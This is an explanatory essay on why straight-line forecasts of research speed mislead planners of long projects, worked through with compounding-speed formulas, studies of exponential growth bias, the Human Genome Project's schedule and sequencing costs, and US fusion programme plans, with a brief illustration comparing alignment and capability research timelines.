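# When linear extrapolation of research speed misleads planners of long technical projects

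## What a straight-line forecast assumes

Linear extrapolation is the simplest way to forecast when a long project will end. The planner measures the current speed of the work and assumes that the rest will go at the same speed. Planners use this method in genome sequencing, fusion power, drug development and construction, and people also use it when arguing about how long it will take to make advanced AI systems safe.

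The method matters most when a project is several years old but only a few percent complete. Suppose a survey team has to map 1,000 blocks of seabed. After three years it has mapped 40, including 32 in the past year. At that year's speed, the remaining 960 would take 30 more years. The team's funders have to decide whether to plan for 30 years, buy more ships or give up. The Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA, was in much the same position in the late 1990s.

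Write W for the remaining work and r for the current speed. The linear estimate is then

L = W / r

which here is 960 / 32 = 30 years. The word "current" carries some weight. Averaged over all three years, the team has mapped about 13 blocks a year, and that speed would give 72 years. So two careful planners with the same logbook can differ by more than a factor of two before either has made any claim about the future.

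### What has to hold

The division gives the right date only if the team keeps mapping 32 blocks a year, without getting better sonar or losing ships or crew. Better sonar may not speed up the mapping, though, if every ship has to queue at one small port to refuel. A step that limits the whole project like this is called a bottleneck.

The forecast also assumes that the amount of work stays constant. If the funders add 8 blocks to the list every year, the backlog shrinks by 24 a year instead of 32, and clearing it takes 40 years rather than 30.

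L also assumes that the blocks are uniform, so that block 900 takes as long as block 9. But a sensible team starts in calm, shallow water. If each remaining block needs twice the ship time of the early ones, the true figure is 60 years. L can also overestimate the time, as when a team spent most of its first two years fitting out ships and will now work faster than its record suggests.

Finally, the forecast assumes that the number of blocks mapped measures progress toward what the funders want. If they want a safe route for a cable, the map might be enough to choose one by block 200, or even the full map might not be enough because nobody has tested the sediment. Adjusting r doesn't fix this, since the planner is dividing the wrong quantity.

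Harder blocks and a growing list both look like falling speed when progress is measured by the backlog, so it is useful to work out how a changing speed affects the finishing date.

### When the speed changes

Suppose better tools raise the team's speed at a steady yearly rate g, the tool growth. After t years the team works at speed r·e^(gt). The work it gets through between now and year T adds up to r(e^(gT) − 1)/g, and the job ends when that sum equals W. Dividing both sides by r leaves L = (e^(gT) − 1)/g, and solving for T gives

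T = ln(1 + gL) / g

For a speed that falls at a steady rate d, put −d in place of g:

T = −ln(1 − dL) / d

This has no solution once dL reaches 1. If speed keeps shrinking at rate d, the team can never complete as much as r/d units of work, so it never finishes if at least that much remains.

If the 30-year survey's speed doubles every two years, g is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, and gL is about 10.4. The survey then finishes in ln(11.4) / 0.35, or about 7 years. If the speed instead halves every 20 years, which sounds like a mild decline, d is about 0.035 and dL is 1.04. The team then approaches 96% of the remaining blocks and never maps the rest.

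The table gives the finishing time of the same job for other rates.

| Time the speed takes to double or halve | Finish if it doubles | Finish if it halves |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 24 years | 42 years |
| 30 years | 23 years | 51 years |
| 25 years | 22 years | 64 years |
| 21 years | 21 years | 140 years |
| 20 years | 21 years | never |
| 10 years | 16 years | never |
| 2 years | 7 years | never |

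The two columns are very unequal, partly because acceleration can save at most the whole 30 years, while delay has no upper limit. The other reason is that the team spends more time working at slower speeds than at faster ones. If speed doubles every two years, the team needs 5.3 years for the first half of the remaining blocks and only 1.8 for the second. If speed halves every 20 years, it maps 48% of them in the first two decades, 24% in the next two and 12% in the two after that.

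Changes in research speed matter little for short projects. A 1% yearly change, up or down, moves a three-year estimate by about two weeks. The effect depends on the rate of change multiplied by the length of the estimate, so long estimates are sensitive even to modest rates. If speed rises or falls by 5% a year, a three-year project takes 2.8 or 3.3 years, while a 30-year project takes 18 years or never finishes. Even if a planner thinks speed is equally likely to double or halve every 20 years, 30 years is not a fair middle figure, because the project would either take 21 years or never finish.

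Mistakes about the amount of work follow the same pattern. In the fast-growth case, doubling the number of blocks would delay the finish from 7.0 years to 8.9. When the speed halves every 25 years, adding 20% more blocks would delay it from 64 years to 227.

A steady g is a strong assumption. To finish in 7 years, the team must eventually work 11 times as fast as it does today, and planners should check whether ships can do that. But the conclusion holds even if the growth stops. If the speed doubles twice in four years and then stays constant, the team still finishes in a little over 9 years. The result that the job never finishes, however, depends on the decline continuing. If the speed falls to half over 20 years and then stays there, the job takes 51 years. The decline formula is best treated as a warning that the 30-year figure is no longer of much use.

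### How people judge compounding

A planner who suspects that tools are improving could put g into the formula. Most people rely on intuition instead, and their intuition about compounding is poor. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to see exponential curves as straighter than they are when judging them intuitively.

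The experimental work goes back to 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a few values of a rising series and asked them to continue it without calculating. A typical series in this line of research runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and reaches 22,026 after five more. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate the 1975 result as the fraction of the true exponent that most people took into account, which was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.2 each year instead of 2.7 and predicts about 400 for the tenth year.

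Having more data points does not help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students the same period of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three. This is probably because people look at the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is divided into more steps. If that carries over to real projects, a manager who reads monthly progress reports may get a worse sense of acceleration than one who reads a yearly summary.

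Inverting the series helps. Timmers and Wagenaar also showed 35 students falling series, and the median student's forecast now reflected more than half of the exponent. The best quarter of students were roughly right. For the survey team, inverting the series would mean tracking ship-days per block instead of blocks per year.

The closest laboratory parallel to a linear forecast comes from research on savings. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked 99 undergraduates how much money would build up from fixed monthly deposits. For $400 a month at 10% interest over 40 years, the median answers were about $2.2 million too low. One group had calculators and instructions to use them. Around 60% of that group added up the deposits and then added 10% once, so their estimates grew linearly over time. Everyone in the group believed the calculator had made their answers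 more accurate, but the group without calculators did about equally well. A spreadsheet therefore won't correct a forecast if the planner enters a linear formula.

Evidence from outside the laboratory that people misjudge compounding is only indirect. Stango and Zinman's 2009 paper used a 1983 survey of American households, and an earlier draft, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, gives the survey's wording. Interviewers asked what $1,000 worth of furniture would cost in total if the buyer repaid it in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate those payments implied. Someone who answers $1,200 might say 20%, but the true rate is about 35%, because the buyer owes less each month and so has the use of the full $1,000 only at the start. According to McKenzie and Liersch's account of the paper, 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low. Stango and Zinman found that households with larger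 errors also borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other household characteristics. McKenzie and Liersch object that forgetting about the shrinking debt is a different mistake from misjudging exponential growth, and the objection seems right.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and classed about a third of them as fully subject to exponential-growth bias. Showing them a simple graph made no difference. Living through exponential growth also does little to correct the bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants guessed the coronavirus case counts of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed practically a straight line, too high for the early days and too low for the last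 two.

The experiment closest to a planner's problem gave mixed results. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele told 459 Swiss students in March 2020 about a country with 974 infections, growing by 26% a day. Without measures to slow the spread, the country would reach a million cases in 30 days. Of the students asked to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. Other students were asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. When Schonger and Sele described the growth as "doubles every 3 days" instead of as a percentage, the share of students whose time estimate was too long fell from 42% to 21%.

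Planners ask "How long until we get there?", so these results are somewhat reassuring. But the students knew that the quantity was growing and by how much. A planner who divides W by r leaves growth out entirely, so the error comes before any misjudgment of growth. Exponential growth bias probably explains why 30 years seems reasonable and 7 years sounds like a sales pitch better than it explains why the planner did the division.

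The bias also does little to explain projects that run late. Stango and Zinman (2007), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, say it applies to decline as well as growth, which would lead people to underestimate how long a slowing project will take. But the students in Timmers and Wagenaar's study handled falling series fairly well. A more likely cause of bad forecasts for late projects is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own work will take.

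### Alignment research and capability research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, such as developing a method for catching a system that misleads its users. Capability research is work on making AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs. Some work, such as training a system to follow instructions, serves both purposes.

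A seabed survey can be scheduled by calendar dates alone, but alignment research must also have its methods ready before capability research produces systems that nobody could safely run without them. The forecast date for those methods can therefore move much earlier and still be too late.

Suppose, for illustration, that at current speeds alignment research would take 30 years, and capability research would take 10 years to build the systems that need aligning. Alignment would then come 20 years too late. If AI tools instead double the speed of both every two years, starting now, alignment takes 7.0 years and capability 4.3. The gap shrinks to under three years, but alignment still finishes second, as it would whenever both speeds grow at the same rate. To finish at the same time, alignment research would have to double its speed about every eleven and a half months while capability research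 kept doubling every two years.

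## Compounding tool speed and the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, called bases, in human DNA. The US government paid for more than half of it, through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. The project's leaders declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early. Scientists had been forecasting its completion since the mid-1980s, and several gave enough numbers for us to check their forecasts.

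### From 100 years to 15

In the mid-1980s the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that reading the genome would take 100 years. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, many biologists agreed, and his estimate would have been about right if technology had stayed at its 1985 level.

A rough calculation supports this. In *The Human Genome Project* (2003), Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the people who ran the project, write that the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s sequenced about 1,000 bases a day. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 8,200 years to read 3 billion bases once, and about 80 laboratories working every day would need 100 years.

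Early estimates of the labour and money needed to sequence the human genome rose fast. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, trace them to a 1985 workshop, where participants expected to spend about $100 million over 10 to 20 years. Within about a year, further workshops had raised the estimated labour from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year.

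The planners knew that the machines of 1988 could not meet a 15-year schedule, and they counted on better ones. A job that would take 100 years at the starting speed takes 15 if speed doubles every 3.4 years, so Baltimore's figure and the committee's could both have been sound.

### The review of 1997

In 1993 the project's managers set goals for September 1998. They wanted enough capacity to read 50 million bases a year and a total of 80 million bases of human sequence completed. That would be under 3% of the genome after eight of the planned 15 years.

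They reached the second goal about ten months early. On 20 November 1997, public databases held about 80 million bases of human sequence in reasonably long stretches, or 2.7% of the genome. Half of that sequence had arrived in the previous six months. These figures come from a review of the project that autumn by JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government (JASON 1997). JASON found it "sobering" that the project would have to average 400 million bases a year to finish by 2005.

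At the speed of the previous six months, 80 million bases a year, the remaining 2,920 million would take 36.5 years. JASON also described the required growth in another way: a capacity of 50 million bases a year would have to double every 18 months. If the actual speed of 80 million doubles that often, the tool growth g is 0.462 and

T = ln(1 + 0.462 × 36.5) / 0.462 = 6.2 years

which points to early 2004. The table shows how the date depends on the doubling time.

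| Time the speed takes to double | Years to finish | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Never doubles | 36.5 | 2034 |
| 5 years | 13.0 | late 2010 |
| 3 years | 9.7 | 2007 |
| 2 years | 7.5 | mid-2005 |
| 18 months | 6.2 | early 2004 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 2002 |

The work actually took 5.4 years. An estimate that assumed speed would double every year would have been eight months too short, and one that assumed doubling every two years would have been about two years too long. The linear estimate was 31 years too long. The starting speed affected the doubling estimates even less than the doubling time did. Using JASON's 50 million bases a year instead of 80 million raises the linear estimate from 36.5 years to 58, but it raises the estimate with 18-month doubling only from 6.2 years to 7.2.

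JASON worked out the 18-month doubling time backwards from the 2005 deadline, though, rather than predicting it. The group added that most observers thought meeting the deadline would take significant technical advances. There was some independent support for the figure. The Joint Genome Institute, the Energy Department's new sequencing centre, planned to go from 57 million bases a year in 1998 to 250 million in 2001, which means doubling every 17 months. It also planned to cut costs from 60 cents a base to 10 cents in four years. But the institute needed funding, so a cautious reader in 1997 might well have discounted its plans.

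By October 1998 the finished total had reached 180 million bases, or 6%. The sequencing centres had added 100 million in eleven months, so the linear estimate of the time remaining was now about 26 years. A correct linear estimate gets one year shorter every year, but this one had become ten years shorter in eleven months. The two totals come from slightly different counts, but a fall that large was a clear sign of acceleration that any planner could have spotted without a formula.

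That month NIH and the Energy Department moved the planned finish from 2005 to the end of 2003. They planned for a capacity of 500 million bases a year at no more than 25 cents a base. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, capacity had reached more than 1,400 million bases a year by November 2002, at under 9 cents a base. The final speed in the 18-month forecast is 1,430 million, so the centres reached that level about 15 months earlier than forecast. They used some of the capacity to sequence the mouse and other species.

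### Where the speed came from

The project used Sanger sequencing to read DNA. Technicians broke the DNA into short fragments, labelled them with fluorescent dyes and sorted them by length in a slab of gel. Each reading covered at most 700 to 800 bases, so software had to assemble the readings by matching their overlaps. JASON found that some centres spent up to half their effort on this assembly and on closing gaps. Preparing and running the gels also took a lot of time and labour.

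Around 1999 the centres began to replace the slabs with capillary machines, which sort the fragments in thin tubes and need far less handwork. Better enzymes and dyes, automated sample preparation and better assembly software had already brought gains. By January 2000, according to Collins and colleagues, the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock. In the mid-1980s, a top laboratory had needed a day to read 1,000 bases. These were raw readings, and the centres had to read each stretch several times to get finished sequence.

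All of this improved the existing method. JASON had listed several possible replacements, such as reading single molecules, and judged none ready for large-scale use. A replacement appeared in the NIH centres' cost reports only in 2008, five years after the project ended.

The growth was also less smooth than an exponential curve. In February 1999, with less than 15% of the genome sequenced, Collins proposed moving a working draft forward by 18 months, to spring 2000. A working draft covers most of the genome but has gaps and more errors than finished sequence, which allows one error in 10,000 bases. To meet the new date, the centres had to raise production tenfold within months. Earlier attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed, and the new capillary machines worked badly at first. The centres still completed the draft by 26 June 2000.

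They also had a competitor, Celera Genomics, which was founded in May 1998 and set out to sequence the genome itself. Public researchers feared that it would charge for access. Celera skipped much of the mapping, broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to reassemble it. Issues in Science and Technology's history concludes that the genome would probably have taken longer without the company, but Collins and colleagues stress that scientists at the large public centres had been calling for a faster pace since the mid-1990s. Nobody can know how the public project would have gone without Celera, but it moved its dates forward twice within nine months of the company's founding, and it is hard to believe that this was a coincidence.

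Larger budgets also increased sequencing capacity, and their contribution can be estimated. According to figures listed by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the total that NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) budgeted for its sequencing centres rose from about $71 million in 1998 to $199 million in 2002, a factor of 2.8. Over the same period, the cost of a finished base fell from about 50 cents to 9 cents, a factor of 5.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 15.6, which is also how much capacity grew between October 1998, when it was 90 million bases a year, and November 2002.

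The figures cover different sets of centres, so they can't support a match this close. Still, the match suggests that better tools contributed more than larger scale. If the project had bought 2.8 times the speed on the day of JASON's count and then stopped improving, it would have needed 13 years. With a flat budget and costs falling as they did, it would have needed 6.7 years. The second figure slightly overstates the effect of the tools. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* points out that large centres had lower costs per base partly because of their size.

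A project can also scale up only so far, while its tools may keep improving without such a limit. NHGRI's sequencing budget peaked in 2002 and was down to $60 million by 2020, while the cost of sequencing kept falling.

### Kurzweil's version

Many people know this history through the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who uses it to argue that people underestimate exponential progress. In the popular version, the project had sequenced 1% of the genome halfway through its schedule, and critics declared it a failure. Kurzweil answers that 1% is only seven doublings from 100%.

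The arithmetic is right, and so is Kurzweil's assumption of yearly doubling. Finished human sequence grew from 80 million bases in November 1997 to about 2,850 million when the project ended 5.4 years later, which is 5.2 doublings.

The details are less reliable and change between tellings. Kurzweil (2006) puts the project at one ten-thousandth of the genome when it began and at 2% after ten of its 15 years. These figures are inconsistent, because ten yearly doublings from one ten-thousandth give about 10%. Yearly doubling from 2% in 2000 would also have finished in mid-2006, after the original deadline. The working draft already covered most of the genome by the summer of 2000. The 15-year schedule reached its halfway point in the spring of 1998, when the finished share was between 2.7% and 6%. A figure near 1% fits the spring of 1997, about six and a half years in.

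A bigger problem is that the low percentage was part of the plan. In his 2001 essay *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, Collins describes how researchers first mapped landmarks along the chromosomes, developed cheaper ways of handling DNA and practised on the smaller genomes of other species. Pilot efforts to sequence human DNA only began in the mid-1990s. Dividing the bases read by the years since 1990 therefore mixes years of preparation with years of production.

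So at the halfway point the project was ahead of its 1993 target, despite its critics' doubts. This weakens the popular version of the story as an argument for other projects. A project that was "only 1% done" could still finish on time because its speed was measurably rising and the planners had paid for the tools that raised it. A project that is 1% done and has not sped up lacks those grounds for expecting to finish on time.

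Well-informed people had real doubts, however, and two of them made a bet. Jared Roach, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, kept the running count of human sequence that JASON used. In 1998 he bet another genome researcher, Trey Ideker, on how many bases would be finished by the end of 2005. Under the terms given in Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?*, Ideker would pay $1 if there were fewer than 2.6 billion, Roach would pay $3 if there were more than 2.8 billion, and nobody would pay for a figure in between.

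They chose the stakes to reflect their shared view of the odds. If the bet was fair, they thought the low result was three times as likely as the high one, so they gave the high one at most a 25% chance. The count came to about 2.86 billion, and Roach paid. A $3 bet is weak evidence of what anyone believed, and the total exceeded the threshold by only 2%. Their doubts may have been more about the last few percent of the genome than about the speed of the work, and doubts about the last few percent were reasonable.

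### The last 8 percent

The project's leaders declared it complete under a formal goal that covered only the part of the genome that contains genes. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?* (2006) reports that the finished sequence came to 92.3% of the 3.1 billion bases that scientists expected in 1995. Part of the shortfall arose because the genome is slightly smaller than expected. The rest consisted of complex regions that the project had excluded.

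At the sequencing capacity of November 2002, the 240 million bases missing from the human genome sequence would have taken about two months, but they took 19 years. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, an international group of researchers, published the first essentially complete human genome in 2022.

The missing regions include long runs of nearly identical sequence, especially around the centre of each chromosome. A 500-base reading from such a run could belong in thousands of places, and a million more readings of that length don't help to place it. Researchers needed machines that could read tens of thousands of bases at a stretch. The tools of the 1990s had become much faster and cheaper, but the length of their readings had increased very little. JASON had warned in 1997 that 1,000 bases might be the method's ultimate limit and that few customers outside the genome projects wanted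 more.

The assumption that every unit of work is alike fails here, and growth in speed hides the failure well. A planner in 2002 would have seen the total number of bases sequenced rising quickly and costs still falling, but could not have told from either trend that the remaining bases were of a different kind.

The number of bases sequenced was also a poor guide to medical benefit, the project's main purpose. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who worked on NHGRI's sequencing programmes, write that the project mostly did not begin to deliver this benefit until years later. Researchers first had to learn how genomes differ between people, and in the early 2000s sequencing hundreds of people would still have cost billions of dollars. Studies have since linked more than 70,000 genetic variants to human traits, but scientists understand few of those links well, and new drugs are still expensive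 even though sequencing has become cheap.

### How far a growth rate can be extrapolated

Planners who accept that tools improve still have to decide how long the current rate of improvement will last. NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001, and its data give planners reason not to extrapolate far ahead. The costs below are from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
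|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 4 years |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 5 years |

The cost collapsed after 2007 because of a new generation of machines. It fell by two-thirds between April and July 2015, as another new model entered use, and then nearly levelled off.

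A planner in October 2007 who extended the cost trend of the previous six years would have forecast $1.3 million for October 2011, about 170 times too high. A planner in October 2011 who extended the trend of the previous four years would have forecast about $8 for October 2015, but the actual cost was about 150 times that. Both planners would have used real data and avoided linear extrapolation.

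The series also has weaknesses. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that most of the figures are calculated from the cost per million bases, with allowances for repeated reading that changed in 2008. The figures also leave out assembly and interpretation. These choices affect year-to-year comparisons, but their effects are small compared with 150-fold errors.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to say in advance how wrong such a forecast might be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it falls by an average amount plus or minus a shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest form of the model, a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, has an expected squared error of about

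K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term covers future shocks. The second covers error in the estimated trend, which grows faster and overtakes the first when τ exceeds m. So once a planner looks further ahead than the record goes back, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond took cost records for 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but they were larger than the simplest form of the model allows because years of unusually fast or slow improvement tend to cluster. Overall, the results support extrapolation, since trends held well enough across very different industries to give forecasts with realistic error bars.

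The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than that of any other technology in the set, by 57% in a typical year, and its decline was also the least steady. Across the set, technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance, but it makes the fastest-improving technologies the hardest to forecast.

Their sequencing data end in 2013, so later costs can be used to test the model. Extending the trend from 2001 to 2013 gives a cost of about $6 per genome in late 2021, when the actual cost was $552. The simple formula puts one standard error at a factor of 21 in either direction, or roughly 30 cents to $127. Two standard errors run from about one cent to $2,600. The actual cost falls within this wider range, so it is consistent with the model, but the range is too wide to use for setting a budget.

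Current prices are hard to compare with the old series. The official figures in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) stop in 2022. In October 2026 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a "$60 genome", which would mean costs have halved about every 17 months since the NHGRI figure of $525. But manufacturers' prices usually cover only the materials for a run, while NHGRI also counted labour, equipment and overheads. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began offering customers a clinical-grade genome for $599. Both prices are far above the 9 cents a genome would cost by now if the 2001–2013 trend had continued.

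An error in the assumed growth rate affects a forecast of a finishing date less than a forecast of a price. In a price forecast, the error compounds for as long as the forecast runs. A fixed job ends, and most of the time saved relative to the linear estimate comes from the first few doublings. If sequencing speed had doubled only every four years after JASON's review, as slowly as costs fell between 2011 and 2015, the genome would have taken 11.5 years. If speed had doubled twice in three years and then stopped improving, it would have taken 10.5 years. Both are about twice the actual time and less than a third of the linear estimate.

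## Stand-in measures and conditional schedules in fusion research

Fusion researchers can't track progress by counting what they promised to deliver, as the Human Genome Project could, because no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity and a half-working one would supply none. Instead, they measure some of the conditions a plant would need. Many of their forecasts have also depended on funding they never received.

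Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Researchers have to heat it to about 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Most research has gone into the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a small fuel capsule so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

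### The triple product and Q

A plasma has to be hot and dense, and it has to hold its heat for long enough. The triple product combines these requirements in one number:

triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre and T is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The confinement time τ is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the power needed to keep the plasma hot.

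Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate the triple product for ST40, a small tokamak built by the British company Tokamak Energy. Its plasma stored about 24.5 kilojoules and absorbed about 2 megawatts (MW), so τ was 12 milliseconds. With a density of 5.5 × 10^19 and a temperature of 9.6 keV, the triple product was 6.3 × 10^18. A tokamak needs roughly 10^21, at about 20 keV, to break even, which means producing as much fusion power as it takes in. ST40's triple product was less than 1% of that.

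The energy gain Q is more direct:

Q = fusion power produced / heating power supplied

Break-even is Q = 1. About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and helps to heat it, so at a given temperature the triple product is roughly proportional to Q / (1 + Q/5). Going from Q = 1 to Q = 10 therefore takes only four times the triple product. Six times the break-even value would make Q infinite, because the plasma would then keep itself hot. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) plots Q / (1 + Q/5) rather than Q because it shows more realistically how much improvement is still needed.

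The triple product and Q are stand-in measures, since each tracks only a necessary condition for a power plant. A higher triple product does not always mean a higher Q. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, has reached a triple product above 10^21 at only 2.6 keV, which is much too cold for break-even. In the best laser experiments, the triple product falls as Q rises because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner.

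Q, in turn, doesn't account for most of the plant. Suppose a plant supplies 50 MW of heating to its plasma, the heating equipment is 40% efficient, and the turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. The heating equipment then draws 125 MW. At Q = 1 the turbines make 40 MW, so the heating uses about three times the electricity the plant generates. The plant generates enough to run its own heating only at a Q of about 5. At Q = 10 it generates 220 MW and has 95 MW left for its magnets, pumps and customers. It also has to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron bombardment and run for most of the year at a price customers will pay, and a machine could reach Q = 10 for ten seconds without doing any of this.

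### The five Logics

Early optimism about fusion had given way to serious doubt by the 1960s, but Soviet results with the tokamak then revived the field. After the oil crisis of 1973 the US government raised its fusion budget, and its planners had to say when a reactor might follow. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave five schedules, which it called Logics, because other people would decide the funding.

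| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | An arbitrary level of research | Possibly never | No total |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III (reference) | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Each date is a conditional schedule, a forecast that holds only if a stated condition is met. Here the condition is a yearly budget.

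The slower paths are not cheaper. Logic II takes 12 years longer than Logic IV and costs $1.5 billion more, because the laboratories must pay their staff every year whether or not anyone is building a reactor. A planner who divides a fixed total cost by a small yearly budget will therefore underestimate how long the project takes. In Logic I, the money keeps people at work but may never produce a reactor. Logic V is the most expensive because it pursues more machines at once instead of waiting to see which ones are needed.

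The dates also depended on physics. With Logic III funding, the planners expected a tokamak reactor in 1995 if the early tests went well and in 2005 if they went badly. For the case where physics results were poor by 1979, they gave no date and planned to reassess in 1982. They also listed 21 things that a demonstration reactor would need. Only four concerned plasma physics, and the other 17 were engineering needs such as superconducting magnets, tritium processing, materials and plant maintenance.

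### What the programme received

Congress and successive administrations funded none of the dated paths. Logic II required yearly spending, adjusted for inflation, to more than double between 1977 and 1990. According to Baldwin and colleagues, spending instead fell to less than half the 1977 level.

The gap between the totals is slightly smaller. Baldwin and colleagues put US spending up to 1990 at about $11 billion in 1990 dollars, $3 billion of it from before the plan. The way they restate the 1976 costs implies that a 1978 dollar was worth about 2.1 dollars in 1990. At that rate, Logic II would have provided about $13 billion between 1977 and 1990 and Logic III about $20 billion, compared with the roughly $8 billion the programme got.

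The first official retreat was the U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985), which dropped the target of a working reactor by 2000, mainly because the energy crisis had eased and a reactor no longer seemed urgent. The new goal was to establish the "scientific and technological base" for fusion, and the plan set no date for a demonstration reactor. The department pointed out that it was planning decade-long projects on yearly appropriations, and that having one large machine under construction made every budget cut harder to absorb. It therefore put more emphasis on developing components separately.

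The 1985 plan also conceded that some problems had turned out harder than expected, and that nobody could yet design a fusion reactor. Besides the need for better magnetic confinement, it listed three large gaps: experience with burning plasmas (which largely heat themselves), materials that could withstand a reactor, and the technology for extracting heat and breeding tritium.

In 1990, Baldwin and colleagues again gave a date for a demonstration reactor. They thought one could run in 2020 if yearly spending rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s. They estimated the remaining US cost at $18 billion, or 30 years of spending at $600 million. The linear estimate was 60 years at half that yearly budget, which was roughly what the programme was then getting.

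This condition was not met either. The next machine in their plan was a US burning plasma experiment, which the Energy Department cancelled in 1991. Congress then cut the fusion budget by about a third for 1996.

### Was it only money?

Fusion's defenders often say that the field was short of money rather than progress, and the budget record supports the claim about money. Logic II would have provided about $1.5 billion a year from 1991 to 2005, in 1990 dollars. At that rate, the programme could have paid the remaining $18 billion by about 2002. This comparison favours the defenders, because the $18 billion assumed that other countries would pay for most of the next large test reactor. But it shows that low budgets account for most of the move from 2005 to 2020, so critics can't treat 1998 or 2005 as failed predictions of what a funded programme would do.

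We can't tell from the record whether a funded programme would have succeeded. Suppose an observer in 1976 gave Logic III a 20% chance of being funded, and gave a funded programme a 50% chance of meeting the 1998 date. Together these gave about a 10% chance of a reactor in 1998. Logic III was never funded, so the missed date was no reason to raise or lower the 50% estimate.

The US built only one of the large new tokamaks in the 1976 plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. The plan scheduled it to start in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in December 1982 and first burned a half-and-half mixture of deuterium and tritium in December 1993. Money was part of the reason for the long wait, but researchers had also found in the early 1980s that plasmas lose heat faster the harder they are heated. TFTR was supposed to get close to break-even, but its best Q with deuterium-tritium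 fuel was under 0.3. The heat loss was a physics problem, though a larger budget would have paid for more attempts to solve it and perhaps for an earlier solution.

The planners estimated that the US made up only about a third of the world fusion effort in 1976. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union also ran large programmes and did not build a demonstration reactor either. This is only weak evidence that the work was harder than the plan assumed, because none of them spent at close to the rate of Logic V.

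### Always 30 years away

*Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot* (Blum, 2026) repeats the running joke that fusion power is always 30 years away. This was almost literally the official position in 1990, when the new plan was 30 years long. The slowest dated path in 1976 had been 29 years long.

A conditional schedule behaves this way when its condition keeps failing. Suppose a programme has 30 years of work left at full funding and receives a fraction f of that funding. In a year it does f years' worth of work, so its forecast date, which always assumes full funding from now on, moves back by

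1 − f years per year

A programme that needs 30 years at full funding to reach its goal still needs 25 more after a decade at half funding. Its projected completion date has then slipped by five years, even though the planners have been consistent.

The formula also gives a rough test of whether underfunding explains a delay. Underfunding alone can't push a date back by a full year every year unless the programme does no useful work. If money is being spent and the date still slips that fast, either the planners have lowered the budget they request, as they did in 1990, or the remaining work has grown.

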